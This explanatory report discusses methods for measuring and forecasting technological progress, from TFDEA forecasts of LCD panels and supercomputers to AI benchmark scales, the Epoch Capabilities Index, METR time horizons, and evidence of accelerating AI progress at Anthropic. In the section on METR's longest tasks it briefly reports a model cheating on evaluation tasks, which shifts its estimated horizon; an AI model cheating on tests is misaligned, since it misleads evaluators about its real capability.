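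LCD panels look like a clearer case of a slowdown. Lim and colleagues used the rate of progress up to 2007 to forecast the release dates of panels from 2008 to 2012. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.89 years, in which performance would grow by about 34% at that rate. Nine panels came out earlier than forecast and 76 later, which Lim and colleagues read as a sign that progress had slowed.

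However, TFDEA forecasts when a level of performance becomes possible, and many manufacturers release ordinary products later than that. One LG panel from 2011 was only 1.5% beyond the 2007 frontier, so its forecast date was early 2007. It counts as almost four years late, although it may not have been designed to match the best panels of its time. Most of the 76 panels could be late for this reason even if the frontier had kept advancing at the same rate. A fairer test would count only panels that were on the frontier when they came out.

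The average error is also weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the test covered only five years. Anyone who guessed 2010 for every panel would have been wrong by at most two years, and by 1.2 years on average if the releases were spread evenly, though a real forecaster would not have known that the test would end in 2012.

Lim and colleagues then used the same 17% a year to project frontier panels for 2017. A representative panel with a 41-inch screen in 2012 would become a 90-inch panel with 2.2 times the pixels and contrast. They acknowledge that a rate including the slower years would have given lower targets, and that living rooms were unlikely to grow. At 8% a year, for example, the screen would reach about 61 inches.

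The rate can also appear to rise. According to *Projection display technology and product trends* (1999), the light output of computer projectors had grown by almost 90% a year since 1993, while list prices had fallen by over 40% a year, so light per dollar roughly tripled every year. Iamratanakul, Anderson and Inman (2005), in *Measuring the Changing Capabilities of Computer Display Projectors Using TFDEA*, found that the rate of change was accelerating, which they considered consistent with the industry's history.

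TFDEA can show an acceleration when progress is steady, because it calculates rates only for products that the frontier has passed. Suppose four devices came out last year, and the frontier has since passed two of them by 20% while the other two are still on it. TFDEA averages only the first two and gives a rate of 20%, but the average over all four is 10%. If the four devices had come out five years ago, the frontier would probably have passed all of them by now, so the average would include slow progress too. Recent rates are therefore biased upwards. In the LCD data, the two highest individual rates, 56% and 32% a year, both belong to panels from 2006, one year before the frontier date. Lim and colleagues attribute the peaks in 2001 and 2006 to breakthrough technologies. They may be right, but the bias would also produce a peak in 2006. An analyst could check an acceleration like the one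 in projectors by measuring early and late periods separately, allowing the same number of years for products to be overtaken in each.

### Rates that vary over time or between products

Durmuşoğlu and Dereli modified TFDEA to avoid assuming a constant rate, tried their version on CDMA, a mobile phone technology, and called the results promising. *Computer assisted technology intelligence* (2018), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, presents software that can vary the rate over time using regression, a neural network or system dynamics, which simulates how causes and effects reinforce or limit one another. The software can also analyse a product's components separately. One promising application and a software design are not enough to show that a changing rate forecasts better than a constant one.

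The LCD data give a good reason to demand such a test. The LCD average was based on 30 panels, spread over ten years. A trend fitted to their yearly rates would have few panels for each year, and the bias towards fast recent rates would tilt it upwards. A forecaster who extended that trend in 2007 could have predicted even faster progress just as the industry was slowing down. Longer averages also gave smaller errors than short ones in the random-walk forecasts of prices.

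The better-tested alternative lets the rate differ between products. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting* (Lim and Anderson, 2014) estimates a separate rate for each segment of the frontier, which may correspond to a family of products. If the fastest devices improve by 40% a year and the cheapest by 10%, an analyst who projects 25% for both will forecast a twofold improvement in 3.1 years. It will actually take 2.1 years for the fastest devices and 7.3 years for the cheapest.

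They tested this on six earlier TFDEA applications, using a rolling origin to repeat out-of-sample forecasts from successive cut-off dates. The segmented rates gave more accurate forecasts than a single average. Each segment contains fewer products than the whole frontier, which makes its rate noisier, so the differences between product families must have been large enough to outweigh the extra noise.

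Each segment still has a constant rate, so this result does not show that rates change over time. A slowdown in the whole industry would make all the segment forecasts too early. But when the mix of products shifts, differences between constant rates can look like a change over time. If eight of ten frontier products in one period are cheap devices that improve by 10% a year and two are fast devices that improve by 40%, the average is 16%. If the proportions are reversed in the next period, the average is 34%, although neither segment's rate has changed. An analyst who finds an acceleration with TFDEA should therefore check whether it also appears within each segment.

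In *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, Lim, Anderson and Shott used TFDEA around 2014 to estimate when a supercomputer would reach one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second. They compared hybrid systems, which combine general processors with accelerators such as GPUs, with two families of design based on many processor cores. They expected either a hybrid or a "manycore" system to reach the target between early 2021 and late 2022. In May 2022, the American machine Frontier, a hybrid with AMD processors and GPUs, took first place on the TOP500 with 1.102 exaflops, as TechPowerUp reported. The forecast, made about seven years ahead, was right even though supercomputer progress had slowed around 2013. But the date also depended on how much governments were willing to spend.

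## How can AI benchmark scores be turned into a rate of progress?

Analysts have to convert AI benchmark scores to an open-ended scale before they can calculate a rate of progress. A score usually stops at 100%, so a model that has reached 60% can never double it the way a supercomputer's speed, which has no upper limit, can keep doubling.

Scores follow an S-curve, usually modeled by the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. If ability starts equal to the test's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7, which looks like a slowdown even though ability is rising steadily.

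An analyst can straighten the curve by calculating the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. For these four scores, this gives 0, 1, 2 and 3. But real benchmarks rarely run from exactly 0% to 100%, and near the top a small error in the assumed maximum changes the result.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to genetics, GPT-4 got 86.4% of the questions right in 2023. The figure rose to 88.7% with GPT-4o a year later and to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Random guessing scores 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the real maximum is around 93%. If p is the score and c is the maximum, the log-odds adjusted for guessing and errors are ln[(p − 0.25)/(c − p)].

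| Measure | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, in percentage points | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds, maximum 95% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds, maximum 93% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Log-odds, maximum 92% | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Progress slowed if the maximum possible score is 95%, held steady if it is 93%, and sped up if it is 92%. Lee adds that differences between scores this close together could be random noise. Scores on a benchmark this near saturation can't show whether the rate of progress has changed.

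Scores near zero also fail to separate models, because a weak model and a much weaker one both get nearly every question wrong. As Epoch AI points out, a benchmark can only compare models that score in the middle of its range, and the best scores move through that range quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

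### One scale for many benchmarks

Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who took different exams. Item response theory solves it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the exams together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point.

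Two benchmarks can be equally difficult but have very different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, estimated a pace for the best models equivalent to roughly 13 to 16 ECI points a year. At that pace, they would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and in two to three years on WeirdML.

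A simple example shows how the method joins benchmarks together. Suppose two tests, X and Y, both have a slope of 1.

- An old model scores 50% on X, so its capability equals X's difficulty.
- A newer model scores 88% on X, so it is 2 units better than the old one. It scores only 27% on Y, so Y is 1 unit above it.
- The newest model scores 73% on Y, so it is 1 unit above Y.

The newest model is therefore 4 units better than the old one, although they never took the same test. This result depends on the slopes as well as the scores. If Y had a slope of 2, the newer model would be half a unit below Y and the newest half a unit above it, so the gap between them would be 1 unit instead of 2.

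Analysts who link SPEC's processor suites also rely on machines with scores on both. The ECI uses all such overlaps between benchmarks at once. The original fit used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The fitted values of C, D and α were those that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now covers 41 benchmarks. It also uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values, and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model. Neither version uses release dates, so a steady rise in the ECI over time is not built into the fit.

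A single number hides differences between models. In the original data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it includes. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice.

### Why the ECI has no percentage growth rate

The data cannot determine the zero or the unit of the scale, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. The original paper set zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

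The difference between those two models looks like a 15% improvement. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same difference would look like 67%. Percentage growth in ECI is therefore meaningless, but an analyst can still say that the index rose by a certain number of points a year, or twice as fast in one period as in another.

ECI behaves like a logarithmic scale in that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML. If ECI rises steadily, the odds therefore grow at a constant percentage rate, which differs between benchmarks.

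### Ability measured in human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty in a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in METR's original paper on the subject, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it for a suite of 228 software tasks:

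1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, usually with about four attempts per task. The human time t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.
2. Each AI model attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
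3. For each model, a logistic regression relates the probability of success p to the human time: ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · log₂ t.
4. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

Suppose a model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with t in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. For the 80% horizon, the left side of the equation is ln 4, or 1.39, which gives 26 minutes. The time the AI model takes doesn't enter the calculation.

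Each model's fitted curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end affects the other. METR (2026) notes that a model that gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by about 25% if the data are edited so that the model passes all the short tasks it failed. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

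Minutes have a true zero, so the horizon has a growth rate and a doubling time in the ordinary sense. The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. An error in one direction, as large as the typical difference between people, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, every horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

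### When is a straight line a constant rate?

The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons plotted in minutes curve steeply upwards. Both mostly reflect the same progress. In the original ECI paper, capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index was launched.

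The table shows invented models that gain 10 ECI points a year, which corresponds to two doublings of the time horizon at that conversion rate. The benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | ECI | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 140 | 73% | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 150 | 88% | 2.7 hours |
| 3 | 160 | 95% | 10.7 hours |

Progress is constant when measured in ECI points, slows down in benchmark scores and speeds up in minutes. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and an analyst can convert any one into another with a monotone rescaling, which changes the gaps between models but not their order. Such a rescaling can make a straight line curve up or down, so a curve on one of these scales is weak evidence that progress itself has sped up or slowed down.

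A sudden trend break is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. Suppose the ECI abruptly goes from rising 10 points a year to rising 20. Measured in minutes, growth also doubles at the break, because one ECI point converts to the same number of minutes just before and just after it. The same is true of any smooth conversion. But new models appear only every few weeks or months, so an analyst has to average over a longer period on each side of the break, and then the choice of scale matters again. A kink in the scale itself, for example where easy tasks give way to a different kind of task, can also look like a trend break.

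### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's regression assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level, and used the same curve for all the models.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

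In a second version, Nguyen and Fithian also gave every task its own difficulty, since two tasks that take people equally long can be very different in difficulty for an AI model. This version also accounts for the similarity of repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than attempts at ten different tasks.

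They tested both versions on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Both predicted success better than METR's straight line on all twelve accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the flat stretch matters more for the early part of the record than for recent years.

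A flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder, can make steady progress look like a burst. Suppose the horizon normally doubles every six months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes is only as hard as one doubling elsewhere. The horizon would then grow fifteenfold in six months before returning to doubling every six months.

METR's chart doesn't show such a burst, because the straight-line formula spreads the change out. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore tracks ability on its tasks better than it tracks the task lengths on its axis. A straight line on the chart means that the odds of success on a given task grow by a constant percentage each year.

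The link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it may also be weak outside software. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found a low correlation for tasks that involve understanding videos.

### Does AI capability have a natural scale?

Lewis accepts that benchmarks can rank AI models but doubts that they can measure how far apart the models are. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths but not 50% better. To say that AI progress is constant or speeding up, an analyst needs a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of capability, as a degree does for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI.

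Epoch AI describes its index as linear and says that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that the size of these steps depends on the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, a gain from 88% to 95% counts as much as a gain from 50% to 73%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain would count less than a third as much as the second. Benchmark data can't settle which is right, because the two fit almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the broad picture stays the same.

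Lewis is more concerned that benchmark designers aim new tests at the current best models. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same improvement in a model raises its score more. The ECI formula corrects for steeper slopes by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models. He calls his evidence for this far from conclusive, because the correction may be working as intended.

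Progress in time horizons is more believable when measured in doublings than in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes, or about 1.3 doublings. If minutes measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how people work. The time a person needs rises roughly exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in task length. The time also depends on who does the task. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired.

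Of the several readers who responded to Lewis online, one wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another argued that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units. That would resolve the complaint that they contradict each other, but not the complaint that neither measures capability.

The best reply to Lewis is practical: forecasters can manage without a true scale.

 

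A prediction that a model will complete half of all month-long software tasks by a certain date can be checked whatever scale the forecaster used. The choice of scale is then part of the forecasting method, and scales can be compared using out-of-sample tests, as Wright's law was compared with the time trend. Lewis comes close to this position when he recommends specific questions over general ones. He considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad summary.

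This reply doesn't justify general claims about speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The models gained 1.9 times as many points a year, but this amounts to 1.9 times as much progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as further down.

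### The longest tasks in the suite

A time horizon is reliable only if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) introduced a version that increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The longest take about 30 hours, and few take 16 or more. Within weeks, a progress report by METR (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated.

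Estimates from METR's suite become less precise as it saturates, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together below the maximum. This is because a model that passes most of METR's longest tasks leaves little evidence of where its limit is. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

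METR warns on its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest and nine times the length of the longest task. If a trend line ends at this model, the choice of scoring rule can determine whether it shows a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

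Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an updated version, which METR released on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

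The new tasks let the suite measure longer horizons but make the trend harder to interpret. If open-ended tasks are harder for AI models than their length suggests, horizons will grow more slowly once models reach those tasks, even if ability keeps rising at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that most of the old tasks followed a nearly straight line, but they see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow it. When METR enlarged its suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new tasks, and the values changed somewhat.

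## Has AI progress sped up since 2024?

Two long AI records rise faster after the first half of 2024 than before it. The first is the capability score behind the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models and finds that the fit is best when the lines meet in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. On the ECI's current scale, Epoch AI puts the two rates at about 8 and 15 points a year.

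The second record is METR's. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, but Kwa and colleagues saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability C into a time horizon, which makes the two records comparable:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of 0.352 units a year doubles the horizon every 6.4 months, and a gain of 0.689 units doubles it every 3.3 months. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's own horizons, so these doubling times are expected to be close to METR's. The similar speed-up in both records (1.95 and 1.75) is better evidence, because the formula multiplies both rates by the same number and so leaves their ratio unchanged. However, the two records cover many of the same models, so they are not fully independent.

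A forecaster who projected the old rate from April 2024 would have been about a year behind after two years and would have predicted a time horizon 12 times too short. A confidence interval would not have helped much to anticipate this error. Ho and colleagues fit a single line to the whole record and found that capability rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), but the rates before and after the break are both outside that interval.

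### How often does the method raise a false alarm?

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data, in which models suddenly start to improve faster while benchmarks get harder at a steady pace. They estimated capability from the scores alone and counted a change as an acceleration if the slope after the estimated break exceeded the earlier slope by a set factor.

If all models start improving twice as fast and the noise is moderate, the method detects the change within two to three months. Noise has the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

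The method is fast partly because it is easy to trigger. In simulated series with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, a detection should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real speed-up.

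The real break of 2024 fell 0.05 short of the detection threshold, which Ho and colleagues had set at a doubling of the rate. That shortfall means little, because the threshold is not a critical value like those Andrews calculated for break tests. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest borrowing better ones from time-series research. The case for the 2024 break therefore depends mostly on whether the faster rate lasted.

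### Time horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for different starting dates. The right-hand column converts them into yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |

If the rate is constant, the three doubling times should be about the same. They are not independent, though, because all three rows include the most recent models. A line fitted to a short record also depends heavily on the first few models. If those happened to be below the long-run trend, the line will be too steep.

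Another check is to project the old rate forward from one early model. Lee gives approximate horizons for several well-known models. The last column shows what the horizon would be if it had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-4's level.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Projection from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
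| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |

At the end of 2024, the best model was barely ahead of the old seven-month trend, but fourteen months later the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was ahead by a factor of almost six. The low end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is still more than twice what the trend projected, so uncertainty about that one model is not enough to explain the whole gap.

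The uncertainty in Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is large enough to hide any further change in the pace of progress in early 2026. By the central estimates, the horizon doubled every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. The doubling time would be eight months if Opus 4.6's horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of the interval, and about six weeks if it were 66 hours, the top. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

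The larger task suite of January 2026 reduced the uncertainty somewhat. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates were too long, they would inflate only the strongest models' horizons and make the end of the trend too steep. For example, if Opus 4.6's horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, the last doubling time would be six months instead of three.

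ErnestScribbler also counted people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR's averages leave out. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but, like the other variations, barely changed the doubling time. Such errors cannot explain the difference between doubling times of 196 and 89 days, though a bias that grows with task length could.

### Which curve forecasts best?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares different descriptions of the speed-up by how well they forecast. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. For each, Epoch AI fitted eight curves:

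- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models
- a line with at most one bend, which BIC could also reject in favour of a straight line
- five curves that steepen over time, from one that accelerates very gradually to one that reaches infinity at a finite date

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was an early example.

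The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and scored its predictions for later models. It then added one model at a time, refitting and rescoring the curves after each addition, until the data ran out. The main measure was the prediction error over the next six months, a horizon Epoch AI had chosen in advance.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, compared with a straight line from 2023. Across the three measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steepening curves forecast individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

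Frequent releases can look like rapid progress because each new model adds another point near the top of the chart. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that fills in a value for every day between record-setting models, and reached the same main conclusions with all four.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not targeted. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

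Two weaknesses bias the comparison towards finding acceleration. First, the idea of a separate line for reasoning models came from hindsight, since no such models existed in June 2024 to fit it to. Second, the repeated tests mostly measure the same event, because most of the predictions concern the months after these models arrived.

Second, the eight curves did not include a random walk with drift, whose forecasts start from the latest value. After a sudden jump, a fitted straight line stays too low for a long time, so it could do worse in this comparison even if the growth rate had never changed. A random walk would have done better than the line, although its forecasts would also keep falling short if the growth rate itself had doubled.

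### A bend or a second line?

A bent line changes slope at the break but stays connected, while two separate lines also allow a jump there. An analyst who fits a bent line to data with a jump will mistake part of the jump for faster growth.

According to a later Epoch AI estimate, the best ECI scores rose by about 6 points a year until September 2024 and have risen by about 14 points a year since. The table shows the average yearly gain since the break, calculated as the total gain divided by the number of years, under three possible courses of progress. The 5-point jump is hypothetical.

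| Course after the break | Measured after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump, 14 points a year | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Jump of 5 points, then 14 a year | 19 | 16.5 | 15.3 |
| Jump of 5 points, then 6 a year as before | 11 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

After one year, a 5-point jump alone looks almost like a doubling of the rate. Over a longer record, it raises the average less because the same 5 points are spread over more years. Without faster growth, an average of 14 points a year over two years would require a 16-point jump, which is most of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Models released after the jump would also have to improve at only 6 points a year.

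According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, the best ECI scores rose at a roughly constant rate before the 2024 break and at about twice that rate, again roughly constant, after it. So reasoning models probably brought a lasting change in the rate, whether or not they also caused a one-time jump in scores.

It is less clear which feature of these models was responsible. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power to answer each question. The extra computing power makes answers more expensive, which the ECI does not take into account.

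### Could it be the steep part of an S-curve?

A period of fast progress could also be the middle of an S-curve that is about to flatten. Epoch AI's comparison cannot test this well, because none of its smooth curves allow for a slowdown.

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. If time horizons had a ceiling of 24 hours and at first doubled every four months, the doubling time would be 4.6 months at GPT-5's level and eight months at 12 hours, the level of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide enough to be consistent with such a slowdown. METR's test suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so it is poorly suited to detecting a ceiling at 24 hours.

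Benchmarks with harder questions are more useful here, and the ECI has risen steadily since 2024 with no sign of a slowdown. If capability follows an S-curve, the models released so far have not reached its flat part. Forecasters cannot tell from the data how high the curve's ceiling is, because curves with very different ceilings look the same until growth starts to slow.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

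METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives evidence of another acceleration, at a single company. It draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), adds that METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

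METR's main result is the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. How firm that number is depends on the question:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's central estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
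| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores under one analysis. The range across analyses is more worrying because its lower end shows hardly any acceleration. The interval is also too narrow if October 2025 was singled out because the chart bends there. Ordinary critical values fail for the same reason when an analyst picks a break date from the data.

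The earlier rate is uncertain too. According to the Infobae news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% above the measured one, the speed-up falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.6.

### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had published a lower estimate, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, with training runs that finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

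Three models at the end of a record strongly influence the slope. If they are unreleased and most of the earlier models were released, they can also make the slope too steep, because a company's best internal model is usually ahead of the best one it sells. The analyst would then be comparing the best public models of 2025 with the best internal models of 2026.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong contributor, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways. Two internal models share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. A gap of that size at the end of a one-year record could add roughly 0.1 to the speed-up, so it matters but does not account for most of it.

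In the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, and no other change of rate. The newer internal models continue to improve too fast for that. In dprkay's version, a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope also increases to 1.63 times its earlier value. As in 2024, the dispute is about how much of the gain was a one-time jump. A longer record should settle it, because a jump will matter less each year.

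### One company or the whole industry?

nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break in the ECI was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up, overtook the others and so determined the industry's frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one break, and the industry's rate did not double twice. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

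In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam likewise attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this. METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

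The frontier can speed up when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, even if neither company changes its pace. Suppose one company's best score is 150 points and rises by 14 a year, while another's is 140 and rises by 20. The second company takes the lead after 20 months, and the frontier then rises by 20 points a year instead of 14. A break test on the frontier would find an acceleration.

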